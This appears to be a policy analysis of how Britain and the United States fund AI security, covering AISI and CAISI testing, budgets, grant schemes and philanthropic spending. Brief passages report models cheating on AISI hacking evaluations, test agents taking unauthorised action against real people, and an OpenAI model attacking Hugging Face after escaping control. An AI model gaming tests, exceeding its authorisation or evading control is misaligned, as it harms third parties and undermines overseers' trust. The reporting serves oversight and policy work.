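AISI tells companies what it finds, and the head of its testing team told the New York Times that the companies try to fix the problems and report back. AISI wrote in its review of 2025 that work with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Companies also describe some of this work in system cards, which cover a new model's tests and safeguards. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the 2026 cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, applies fixes and tests again.

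Companies would look for such weaknesses without AISI. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Extra testers can still help because each may find a gap the others missed, so this work is closer to Varian's total-effort case than to his best-shot case. AISI can also compare rival companies' safeguards, which no company could easily do itself. But its findings are only partly a public good, because it restricts much of its research to certain government agencies and companies.

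CAISI's contribution to safeguards is harder to see, since Transformer found no vulnerabilities credited to it in the same system cards. CAISI's visible output is mostly evaluations of Chinese models, including the one reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and a December 2025 test of Kimi K2 Thinking.

This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work. CAISI has about a sixth of AISI's funding, the US government reportedly stopped it from publishing its assessments in June 2026, and it may have given companies findings that they never credited. But CAISI does not seem to have been decisive when the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 that month. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that a jailbreak discovered by Amazon prompted the restriction.

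### What the tests depend on and cannot measure

Neither institute can require a company to hand over a closed model. AISI has no regulatory power and does not learn how the leading models were trained. A company that disliked AISI's findings could refuse access to its next model, which gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download them, including testers and criminals.

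Results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. AISI limits this by counting tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. It allows 2.5 million tokens per task when estimating task lengths and 100 million in The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100 million limit. With no limit on the shorter tasks, the best models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a task length. Hackers using stolen accounts do not pay for their computing, so they might get more out of a model than the tests suggest.

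Scores can also be too high, because a model that takes a shortcut to the answer may get credit for a skill it lacks. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

Testing can itself cause harm. During what AISI called a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and tightened the security of its tests. The agents malfunctioned rather than being misused, but a funder should count such accidents among the risks of testing.

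Above all, a test cannot show how often misuse occurs or whether a fix prevented any harm. After a provider fixes a jailbreak, some criminals will move to another one or to an open-weight model, much as banned users do. If nobody but AISI would have found the jailbreak, the fix stops no one. The system card would describe the fix in the same way however many criminals the fix stopped.

Providers could supply part of the missing evidence by searching their records for earlier uses of each jailbreak that testers report. They would then know whether criminals had found it first, and could tell testers which kinds of weakness people actually exploit.

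## What governments spend on their own institutes and agencies

Most of the public money that Britain and the United States have announced for AI security pays for testing models or for general defences against hackers and disease. Hardly any of it appears to pay for detecting actual misuse or identifying who is responsible.

Budget figures are easy to misread because a government can announce the same money several times before anyone spends it. In the United States, the president proposes a budget. Congress can then authorise spending up to a stated amount, but an agency gets money only when Congress appropriates it in a separate law. In Britain, the Treasury plans departments' budgets several years ahead and the Chancellor adds to them in an annual Budget.

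An agency may also be slow to use its funding. For the 2025 fiscal year, Congress gave NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, $51 million for all its AI work. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the agency committed only $38 million that year. It expected to catch up in 2026 by committing $70 million, $14 million more than that year's appropriation.

### The AI Security Institute's yearly budget

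In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became AISI later that year. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which ran AISI until 2026, later published a plan that allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025).

DSIT described the £60 million as enough to maintain AISI's current operations. The amount stays the same in cash, so if prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth about £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices. DSIT also warned that its figures might not match what its organisations eventually spent.

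AISI still advertises £66 million "per financial year", which matches the plan only for 2025/26. A New York Times report of May 2026, published in India by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, gives a much larger figure of £360 million. The report gives no period or breakdown, but this cannot be a yearly budget and is probably a total for several years. DSIT's allocations from 2025/26 to 2029/30 come to £306 million, and the other £54 million could be money that AISI received earlier.

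The newspaper published its £360 million figure five months before the government promised AISI £120 million in October 2026, so the figure is not the sum of that promise and the £240 million in DSIT's plan.

AISI's budget understates its resources because the institute also has priority access to government computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. Other researchers use the same machines, so only part of that sum counts towards AISI's resources, but a private laboratory with £60 million a year would have to buy its own computing.

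Little of AISI's work involves looking for misuse that has already happened. Of the seven research areas it gives as examples, two are directly about misuse (hacking and the strength of companies' safeguards), and a third, AI's influence on people's views, is partly about it. The others include whether models behave as their developers intend and how society can adapt to AI. Even the hacking research is about what models could do for an attacker, rather than attacks that have already happened. AISI also has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

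The part of AISI that deals most directly with crime is a team it formed in February 2025 with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes it as a criminal misuse team that would research a range of crime and security problems. The announcement gave the team no separate budget. A tenth of AISI's money would be £6 million a year, but no published figure shows whether the team receives more or less than that.

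In July 2026 the government announced that it would abolish DSIT and move its AI policy work and its work with the AI Security Institute (AISI) to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). AISI now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office. The move need not change AISI's funding, but it will make spending harder to track from year to year, because later figures will appear in another department's accounts.

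AISI's work also depends on access to frontier models, which funding does not guarantee. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI had resumed testing them, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. During such a block, AISI would still have to pay its staff, but they could not test the newest closed models.

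### What Britain added in October 2026

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published shortly before the Budget of October 2026, set out plans to give AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and developing technical standards.

HM Treasury did not say over how many years AISI would receive the money. It would add £40 million a year if spread over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, raising AISI's budget from £60 million to £100 million, but only £12 million a year if spread over ten years.

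The largest security item was £165 million for biosecurity. Of this, £100 million was for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for monitoring biological threats and developing treatments and other countermeasures.

The lab will use AI to detect diseases and will not, at least initially, look for people who misuse AI. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which appears to reproduce the government's own description, says the lab's initial tasks are to spot biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. This work would be as useful against a natural epidemic as against a virus made with a chatbot's help. That is a good reason to fund it, but it also means that most of the £100 million is not spending on AI misuse.

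OpenAI and Anthropic promised the lab up to £200 million of support between them. OpenAI offered £100 million in computing and credits for using its models, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic offered up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support.

These promises are worth less to the lab than £200 million in cash, because it cannot pay a virologist with credits or use Anthropic's credits to buy another company's model. They may also cost the companies less than their stated value. For example, if a company charges £10 for computing that costs it £4 to supply, £100 million in credits will cost it £40 million. The arrangement gives the lab a reason to stay on good terms with both companies, although this would matter more if its job were to investigate misuse of their models.

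HM Treasury announced £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve the country's defences against hackers. The £60 million includes a £25 million fund for British AI and cybersecurity companies. The Treasury also announced £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI to search for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

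There is some evidence that this approach works. Infosecurity Magazine reports that government staff used frontier AI to find more than 400 software flaws in public-sector systems, which they then repaired. Narayan also said that the government's central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Once a flaw is repaired, no attacker can exploit it, including one who uses an open-weight model on a private computer. Repairs do not prevent romance scams, however, because the scammer does not need to break into anything.

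The Budget added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit will investigate and respond to incidents involving "rogue" AI agents, after several cases in which models hacked organisations during testing. It is the only item in the package whose stated purpose is to investigate harmful behaviour by AI systems after it happens.

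These incidents are malfunctions, so the unit's work differs from misuse detection. But investigators often won't know at the start whether an agent attacked a hospital by itself or on a criminal's instructions. They would have to examine the agent's records to find out, so the unit will probably uncover some misuse. It is unclear whether the unit would pursue those cases or pass them to the police.

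### Reconciling the totals for the British package

News reports give different totals for the October announcements because they count different things. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* put the package at around £600 million before the Budget. *Budget Bytes*, an analysis by Britain's technology trade association, techUK, put it at more than £700 million after the Budget, including more than £415 million for AI security.

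The £415 million is the sum of the biosecurity money, AISI's £120 million and the two cyber projects. The larger totals also include money for chip design, regional mayors and investment in British AI companies, so reading CNA's headline literally would mean counting an £18 million chip design academy as security spending.

Professional Security also lists £154 million for stronger cyber defences. This probably includes the £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre, in which case only £24 million of it is new. Adding that £24 million and the £40 million unit to the £415 million would give a total of £479 million. If the £154 million is entirely separate, the total would be £609 million.

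Biosecurity and cyber defence account for about two-thirds of the smaller total and nearly three-quarters of the larger one. AISI's £120 million is between a fifth and a quarter of either total. None of the items is specifically for detecting or analysing misuse.

Earlier in 2026, the UK government (2026) announced £90 million over three years for cyber resilience, including that of small and medium-sized businesses. The money will go through existing schemes and is also for general defence.

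Industry welcomed the package, and techUK had asked for more AISI funding in its own submission to the Treasury. This support suggests that technology companies find public testing useful, perhaps because it saves them money or makes customers trust their products. It is weaker evidence that testing is the best use of the money for everyone else. James Mackay, chief executive of the security company MetaCompliance, complained in Professional Security that the funding was mostly for national-level defence, while many attacks begin with human error. His company trains staff, so he also has an interest, but his point fits the evidence on fraud.

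The sums are small compared with the spending of the companies whose models the government tests. CNA notes that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in the previous year. AISI's additional £120 million (about $160 million) is little more than 1% of that, and may have to last several years.

### Why CAISI's budget appears as $10 million, $11 million, $27 million and $28 million

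CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the 2026 appropriation as "up to" $10 million.

NIST's 2027 budget request would add $16 million to CAISI's existing base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. However, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, shows an increase from $11 million to $28 million.

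A small inflation adjustment probably explains both differences. NIST added $0.947 million for inflation to its whole AI budget before requesting $16.053 million more for CAISI. If it counted all of the inflation adjustment as CAISI's, the calculation would be:

10 + 0.947 + 16.053 = 27

The first two numbers add up to $10.947 million, which rounds to the $11 million base. The last two add up to $17 million, the increase that Gates and Szakal give. They seem to have added this increase to the $11 million base, which counts the inflation money twice. If so, CAISI had $10 million and NIST wanted it to have $27 million.

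Congress would still have to approve the request. As of mid-June 2026, the House and Senate had not agreed on a budget for 2027. The House's draft gave NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, close to the $729.2 million requested, but Gates and Szakal do not show how much of it was for CAISI. NIST's request would also cut the agency's total budget by more than half, largely by ending one-off projects and a programme for small manufacturers, and would take $4.5 million from its work on cybersecurity and privacy.

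### What the additional CAISI money would buy

Of the proposed $16 million, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models for abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations. CAISI also has commercial and political aims, since NIST says that the work should promote American AI abroad and support models that protect "free speech and American values".

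NIST proposes to judge the results by counting reports. With the increase, CAISI would publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027, rising to twelve a year from 2029. Without it, CAISI would publish four, rising to five. This target is easy to check, but CAISI could meet it every year without identifying any criminals. The target is also hard to reconcile with the government's reported decision in June 2026 to stop CAISI from publishing its assessments.

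The planned staff reflect the same priorities. NIST would create 34 posts, including five for AI research scientists, five for evaluation scientists and two for senior specialists in offensive hacking. No job title describes a fraud investigator or threat analyst, though some of the technical staff could presumably do such work.

Most of the technical posts pay about $144,000 or $169,000 a year. Adding a team of twenty analysts at the lower salary would cost $2.9 million a year, or about $3.9 million with benefits at the rate in NIST's request. The larger figure is about a seventh of the $27 million. Salaries are a smaller obstacle than access to evidence, most of which is in the private records of AI companies.

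Recruitment may be harder than it appears from the figures. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to recruit talented people for temporary "tours of duty", and agreed that it could benefit from more resources.

### The bill to put CAISI into law

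CAISI exists at the government's discretion. H.R. 9363, a bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would put it into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The bill's amount is double CAISI's 2026 budget but less than the $27 million the administration requested. Obernolte called it insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's Republican chairman said he supported a higher figure, and its senior Democrat said she would have voted for Obernolte's amendment.

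A budget of $100 million would be somewhat larger than the £60 million (about $80 million) a year that DSIT planned for AISI, but it would again be smaller if AISI received its extra £120 million over three years. Obernolte's figure is a politician's estimate of the cost of a growing list of duties, and is not based on how much harm each additional dollar would prevent.

Obernolte defended the larger sum at the July hearing by citing an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. OpenAI had just disclosed that one of its models had carried out the attack after escaping control. Britain's new £40 million unit also responds to malfunctions of this kind. Such malfunctions are serious and more dramatic than thousands of small frauds, which may be one reason American and British politicians have funded work on them.

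Another bill that the committee approved in June is closer to threat analysis. It would require NIST to run a voluntary programme for tracking flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems. The programme could spread warnings about jailbreaks beyond the companies in the Frontier Model Forum, but it would not record who exploits the weaknesses.

### Testing, detection, analysis and general defence

The main British and American figures are in the table. None of them is an amount that a body has actually spent.

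| Body or programme | Amount | Period | What it pays for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66m | 2025/26 | Testing and research | Planned |
| AISI | £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Testing and research | Planned |
| AISI, addition | £120m | Not stated | Testing, research and standards | Announced October 2026 |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Not stated | General defence against disease | Announced October 2026 |
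| Other biosecurity work | £65m | Not stated | General defence against disease | Announced October 2026 |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | First phase, no dates | General defence against hacking | Announced October 2026 |
| Vulnerability centre | £70m | Not stated | General defence against hacking | Announced October 2026 |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Not stated | Investigating AI agents that malfunction | Announced October 2026 |
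| UK cyber resilience schemes | £90m | Three years | General defence against hacking | Announced April 2026 |
| CAISI | $10m | Fiscal 2026 | Testing and research | Appropriated |
| CAISI | $27m | Fiscal 2027 | Testing and research | Proposed by the administration |
| CAISI, under H.R. 9363 | $20m a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | CAISI's work in general | Proposed; approved in House committee |

Testing has the clearest budgets because governments created institutes to do it. General defence receives more money, but it would be needed even without AI, and much of it deals with attackers who don't use AI. Only the £40 million unit has investigation as its main task, and it is meant to investigate malfunctions rather than misuse.

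No row in the table is specifically for threat analysis. AISI and CAISI analyse threats in a broad sense, by estimating what the next model might let a hacker do. Investigating a particular gang requires different evidence and usually different staff. AISI's criminal misuse team may do some of this work, but its cost is not listed separately from AISI's total.

This division of the money may be sensible. Governments can repair their own software without asking anyone and can test a model if its developer agrees, but detecting misuse usually requires access to private conversations. A finance minister with £10 million to spend might reasonably pay to repair flaws in hospital computers before funding an analysis of misuse if nobody has arranged access to the records it needs.

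The argument is weaker for fraud. Repairing software and testing capabilities do little to stop romance scams, so governments have funded the defences that help least against this kind of misuse.

Several other countries have created institutes, including Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. The New York Times described AISI as one of the largest and best-funded efforts of its kind, so most of the others probably have less to spend. They may not look for misuse, since AISI itself mostly tests models.

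### Police and intelligence budgets

The published figures leave out some spending on detection and analysis, because police forces do some of this work as part of their ordinary duties. A detective who traces the payments in a romance scam costs the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages. A force could separate out the cost of AI misuse only if it recorded which cases involved AI, and victims often cannot tell.

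Multiplying a fraud unit's budget by the share of its cases known to involve AI would not reliably measure its spending on AI misuse. If a unit spends £10 million and can confirm AI in 7% of its cases, the resulting figure of £700,000 would be misleading, because the unit might have missed many AI-assisted cases and would have had to investigate most of the known ones anyway.

Spending by intelligence agencies could change the total more. HM Treasury's *Spending Review* (2025) gave Britain's agencies a budget increase of £600 million above inflation over the review period, partly to keep up with technology and threats from hostile states. It did not specify how much would go to AI work. If the agencies used 5% of the increase to analyse AI misuse, that would be £30 million, half of AISI's planned budget for one year.

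Some such work is likely, since AISI already cooperates with Britain's national security agencies. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications. The National Cyber Security Centre, which will host the new vulnerability centre, is part of GCHQ. The centre is also due to receive money to expand in Manchester, but CNA reports that the government did not specify the amount.

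Secret spending would probably fill the gap unevenly. Intelligence agencies have strong reasons to study foreign states' hackers and people seeking biological weapons, but less reason to study a gang that steals a few thousand dollars at a time, unless the gang also works for a foreign government. Even a large secret budget for AI could leave everyday fraud almost unstudied.

Secrecy also limits who benefits. If an agency worked out how a group was using AI and told only ministers, its analysis would be useful but not a public good in the economists' sense. A bank could not use the findings to protect its customers, and an outside researcher might repeat the work without knowing it had already been done. The agency could reduce these problems by publishing a warning without revealing how it got the information.

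Governments could make the spending easier to judge, without naming targets or methods, by publishing one yearly total for all police, intelligence agency and AI institute staff who investigate AI misuse. The total would be imprecise, since many of those people also work on other crimes, but it would show whether a government employed ten such investigators or a thousand.

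## What researchers and funders say about grants

Governments also pay universities and non-profits to study AI security. Grants could support work on misuse that government institutes don't do, and academics are usually freer than police forces to publish their results. But most of the money so far has gone towards making AI systems more reliable or harder to attack.

### British grants for outside researchers

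In March 2025 AISI opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for academics and non-profits worldwide. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists preventing misuse among the fund's topics. Grants range from £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could support 25 to 100 projects.

UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists four priority areas for the fund: safeguards against misuse, control of AI systems, resilience, and alignment, which means making a system's goals match what people intend. A project on safeguards might make a model harder to jailbreak without studying what criminals are doing. AISI does not appear to have published a list of winners, so outsiders cannot check how much of the money went to work on misuse.

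The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Grants* asks for research that would not happen without the fund's support. This condition guards against public money merely replacing private money, a risk that Varian's model illustrates. It is hard to enforce because every applicant has a reason to say that nobody else would pay. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones. Unlike a university, a small charity might struggle to pay an investigator while it waits for the money.

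The AI Security Institute (AISI) named the winners of an earlier scheme, which aimed to protect the institutions and infrastructure that use AI. *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 projects, selected from more than 300 applications. Each could receive up to £200,000, so the total was at most £4 million.

Judging by the titles, only one project, a study of AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents, clearly concerns hostile use. On a generous reading, three more do, covering the reliability of online information, AI that works out where a photograph was taken, and privacy risks from wearable devices. Most of the others deal with topics such as judges' use of AI or the data that train self-driving cars. A University of Nottingham project is developing ways to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them. Its methods might help misuse investigators, although that is not its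 purpose.

AISI's largest scheme, the Alignment Project, is almost entirely about malfunctions. It has £27 million for alignment research, and its first 60 projects came from more than 800 applications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Some of that money is private, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

### Research that intelligence agencies help to fund

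Britain launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024 as a partnership between universities, industry, government departments and intelligence agencies. LASR (2024) puts the government's initial contribution at £8.2 million. UKAuthority's *Government sets up Laboratory for AI Security Research* reports that ministers invited industry to add to it.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* describes the laboratory's mission as reducing risks both "to and from AI". Only the risks from AI include misuse. TechRadar's *UK Government reveals all on its new bid to boost AI Security* describes work on vulnerabilities in AI tools and the wider digital world, and support for ten doctoral students at Oxford. Most of this seems likely to protect AI systems from attackers, rather than people from attackers who use AI.

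Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which intercepts foreign communications, shares the cost of university research equally with the science funding council NSERC. CSE's *CSE and NSERC to fund research on robust, secure and safe artificial intelligence* (2024) announced C$5.6 million over four years for 18 researchers at four universities. Their stated goals include training models without reliable data, making models easier to interpret and supporting audits, but not detecting misuse. The partnership's second award, in 2025, was for research on analysing unstructured data.

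The grant pays only for unclassified research, which the academics can publish. But NSERC required at least one lead researcher to qualify for a top-secret clearance and spend two weeks a year on classified work at CSE. Other professors and students have to take part too, and CSE can reject members of the team. External reviewers judge the applications on merit, and CSE then chooses among the fundable ones, partly by their likely effect on its operations.

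This arrangement gives outsiders supervised access to problems, and perhaps evidence, that they could not otherwise see. An AI provider or a police force could host academics studying misuse in much the same way. But the host would gain considerable influence over what the academics studied, and the public would see only part of the results.

### How much of the grant money concerns misuse

No funder publishes how much of its funding goes to work on misuse, so any estimate depends on how broadly one interprets the grant descriptions. The estimates below assume that the Challenge Fund divided its money equally among its four priorities and that every systemic-safety project received the maximum grant.

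| British programme | Total | Amount that plausibly concerns misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge Fund | £5m | £1.25m |
| Systemic-safety grants | Up to £4m | £0.2m to £0.8m |
| LASR | £8.2m | Unknown |
| Alignment Project | £27m | Little or none |

The four programmes total about £44 million. The share for misuse is 3% to 5% if none of LASR's work concerns it and could reach 23% if all of it does, though the lower figures are probably more accurate. The £1.25 million would pay mainly for better safeguards, so the amount for detection and threat analysis is smaller than that.

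Canada's own AI Safety Institute has made small grants that are more relevant. Brooks (2025), *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, reports that the institute's research programme gave ten projects C$100,000 each for one year. One of the ten is a tool to detect foreign interference, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* reports two further awards of C$700,000 each, one of them for protecting courts from AI-generated content. The foreign interference and court projects, the two that address misuse, account for C$800,000 of the C$2.4 million, or a third.

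Much larger sums go to safer AI design. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the Canadian and German governments are giving C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit building an AI system to monitor other AI systems. That is more than 50 times the Canadian intelligence agency's first joint award. LawZero's system might eventually help catch misuse, but its main purpose is to stop AI agents from misbehaving.

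Two US government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, developed a new programme called AI Forge with CAISI. It offers American universities 12-month awards, capped at $1.5 million each in the first round. It covers interpretability, control and resistance to attack, and only the last is close to misuse. AI Forge expects researchers to release their results under open-source licences, which would make the results public goods. In August 2026 its website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

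### Who the Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA consulted

The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (July 2026) examines why there is so little independent research on AI-assisted hacking. The Forum wrote it with CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, after consulting researchers and funders in ten countries. The paper covers research to anticipate misuse, and the Forum's companion paper covers misuse that has already happened. Both are about hacking, so they offer little guidance on funding for work on fraud.

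Researchers complained that funders treat their work as either AI development or cybersecurity, then judge it by criteria that fit neither. Some said reviewers considered their projects too applied for research grants and too immature for deployment funding. They therefore proposed what funders wanted rather than what they thought most important. Funders said they coordinated with one another only ad hoc. A respondent at an international organisation added that tests rely too heavily on English and on wealthy countries, and so underestimate risks elsewhere.

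These complaints are plausible, but the paper doesn't give the number of respondents. They came from ten countries, which could mean a dozen people or several hundred. Respondents also chose to take part, and researchers who have just lost a grant may be more willing than recent winners to fill in a questionnaire.

Many respondents depended on grants, so they would benefit financially if funders accepted that the field was neglected. Anonymity makes it easier to criticise a funder, but it prevents readers from checking whether a complaint comes from a strong applicant or an unsuccessful one. Funders' complaints about their own procedures deserve more weight, because funders gain little by admitting faults.

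The consultation's questions may have influenced the answers. *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research*, the Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA's questionnaire for funders, begins by describing research on misuse as fragmented and short of resources. It then asks funders where they see the widest gaps, and whether low success rates push applicants towards cautious proposals. Respondents could skip questions, so the number of answers probably varied by topic. The consultation helps identify obstacles that some researchers and funders face, but it cannot show how common those obstacles are.

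### Five practical obstacles

The Forum's paper lists five obstacles to joint work by specialists in AI safety and cybersecurity:

- They have no shared way of modelling threats. Cybersecurity specialists start from recorded incidents, while AI safety researchers often start from abilities that attackers have not yet used.
- They cannot easily reproduce or compare one another's tests, and no agreed standard defines adequate evidence.
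- Independent researchers can use the strongest models, and data on how those models behave, only on terms that developers set and can withdraw.
- Realistic tests need a lot of computing, so a researcher with little money may underestimate what a model can do.
- Few people combine AI skills with practical security experience, and companies offer them better pay and equipment than universities do.

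Other evidence supports some of this list. Limited computing and access have constrained AISI's tests. A researcher in Switzerland told the consultation that "we already broadly know what we need to study" but lack a common, controlled setting in which to study it.

Some of these obstacles matter more than others to people who study real misuse. An analyst tracing a gang needs little computing power and has no use for a standard hacking test, but can do almost nothing without records from providers, banks or police. A larger grant would not oblige these organisations to share their records.

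### Is allocation a bigger problem than the total?

The Paris Peace Forum argues that the main constraint is how funders allocate money, more than a shortage of it. AI safety funders and cybersecurity funders each built programmes for their own field, so a proposal that combines the two does not clearly fit either field's programmes. Its paper cites earlier research that found interdisciplinary proposals succeed less often, and that the disadvantage shrinks when funders do not organise assessment by discipline.

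The British figures somewhat support the argument. If funders moved a tenth of the Alignment Project's £27 million to misuse, the extra £2.7 million would more than double the £1.5 million to £2 million that the other AISI schemes plausibly spend on it. However, alignment research would lose the same amount, and some donors gave specifically for alignment.

But the paper also describes the area between AI safety and cybersecurity as having almost no funding, which is itself a shortage. Several governments have no existing grant scheme whose priorities they could change, so they would have to create a grant budget before they could allocate it better. According to the Forum, Germany's new AI security institute and Japan's AI safety institute test models but do not fund outside research. Italy earmarked up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, but that money goes to companies as venture capital.

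### Forecasts that change faster than grants

The Forum's best example of why slow allocation matters comes from AISI, which within three months cut its estimate of the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks AI can complete from eight months to 4.7. An American philanthropic funder told the consultation that it takes about five months at best to go from inviting proposals to paying out.

Suppose a funder takes five months to award a grant and the project then lasts a year. If the doubling time is eight months, models will be able to complete tasks about four times as long by the end of the project as when the team applied. If it is 4.7 months, the tasks will be about 12 times as long. A team that designed its tests for the slower forecast would probably find them far too easy if the faster one proved right.

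The example applies less well to other work on misuse. A method for tracing payments or linking a gang's accounts can still be used after the next model is released. Studies like these need long-term funding more than they need fast funding.

Public funders are not necessarily slow either. AISI's published timetable for the Challenge Fund allows two to four weeks for an initial decision, about two for a full application and four for the final decision, or eight to ten weeks in all before the parties sign an agreement. The Canadian scheme took nine months from its first deadline in October 2023 to the announcement in July 2024.

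Competing for grants also takes up researchers' time. Fewer than 7% of applicants won a systemic-safety grant. If each of the 300 applications took four weeks of work at £1,500 a week, applicants spent £1.8 million worth of time competing for at most £4 million.

The paper suggests several remedies from other fields, such as reserving some money for risky projects or treating sharp disagreement between reviewers as a sign of promise. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has drawn lots among applications that passed a quality threshold. A lottery could spare reviewers from distinctions they cannot make reliably, but it would not have removed the bottlenecks the American funder named, which were board approval and payments abroad.

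### What the ratio of 400 to 1 counts

The Forum says that for every $400 invested in advancing AI capabilities, about $1 goes to philanthropically funded research on AI safety and security. The ratio compares "hundreds of billions" of dollars a year with about $200 million, according to a note in the paper.

The Forum's ratio of $400 to $1 is inconsistent with hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, because philanthropic funding of $200 million would then correspond to only $80 billion. The paper's source for investment is Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI, which found that corporate investment more than doubled in 2025. AI to ROI gives the survey's figures in *The 2026 Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report*, and none of them produces the Forum's ratio.

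| Investment in 2025 | Amount | Ratio to $200m of philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| All corporate investment in AI | $581.7bn | About 2,900 to 1 |
| Private investment in AI | $344.7bn | About 1,700 to 1 |
| Private investment in generative AI companies | $170.9bn | About 850 to 1 |

The gap is therefore larger than the Forum states, but none of these ratios measures public spending on misuse. The investment figures count money for AI businesses in general, including those that sell existing technology and do not develop stronger models. The philanthropic figures cover all AI safety and security research, most of which is not about misuse, and leave out government grants, government institutes and AI companies' own safety teams.

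A ratio also cannot show how much society should spend. Under Samuelson's condition, the right amount depends on what the next unit of analysis is worth, regardless of whether investors have put $80 billion or $580 billion into AI.

### Philanthropic money beside public money

Private foundations began paying for AI safety research well before governments did. The Forum reports that Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had granted about $330 million for work related to AI risk by 2023. Longview Philanthropy, based in Britain, directed more than $50 million to the subject in 2025. Until recently, hardly any philanthropic money went to work on AI-assisted hacking.

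The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced in July that it aimed to give $100 million by 2031 to reduce security risks from new technologies. Its priorities are protecting critical infrastructure, reducing weaknesses that new technologies create, and supporting international rules. The programme also covers biotechnology and quantum computing, so only part of the money, which averages $20 million a year, will go to work on AI misuse. If half did, that would be $10 million a year, equal to CAISI's entire budget for 2026.

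One of Hewlett's exploratory grants pays for threat analysis in the strict sense. Vanderbilt University (2026) received $2.5 million (about £1.9 million) to study how people use AI in influence campaigns. That is roughly as much as AISI's grant schemes plausibly spend on misuse in total.

AI companies also fund outside research through the AI Safety Fund, which they set up with several foundations in 2023. Its initial commitments came to more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a project at the California Institute of Technology to detect biological threats that imitate known proteins.

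Foundations can pay for subjects that governments neglect, but their support can also end, sometimes suddenly. Hewlett ended its earlier cybersecurity programme in 2023, as planned, after giving $160 million over a decade. A research fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months, but it closed when the exchange collapsed in 2022, and some recipients abruptly lost their support. Such a loss would be especially hard on an investigator who needs several years to build contacts with banks and police.

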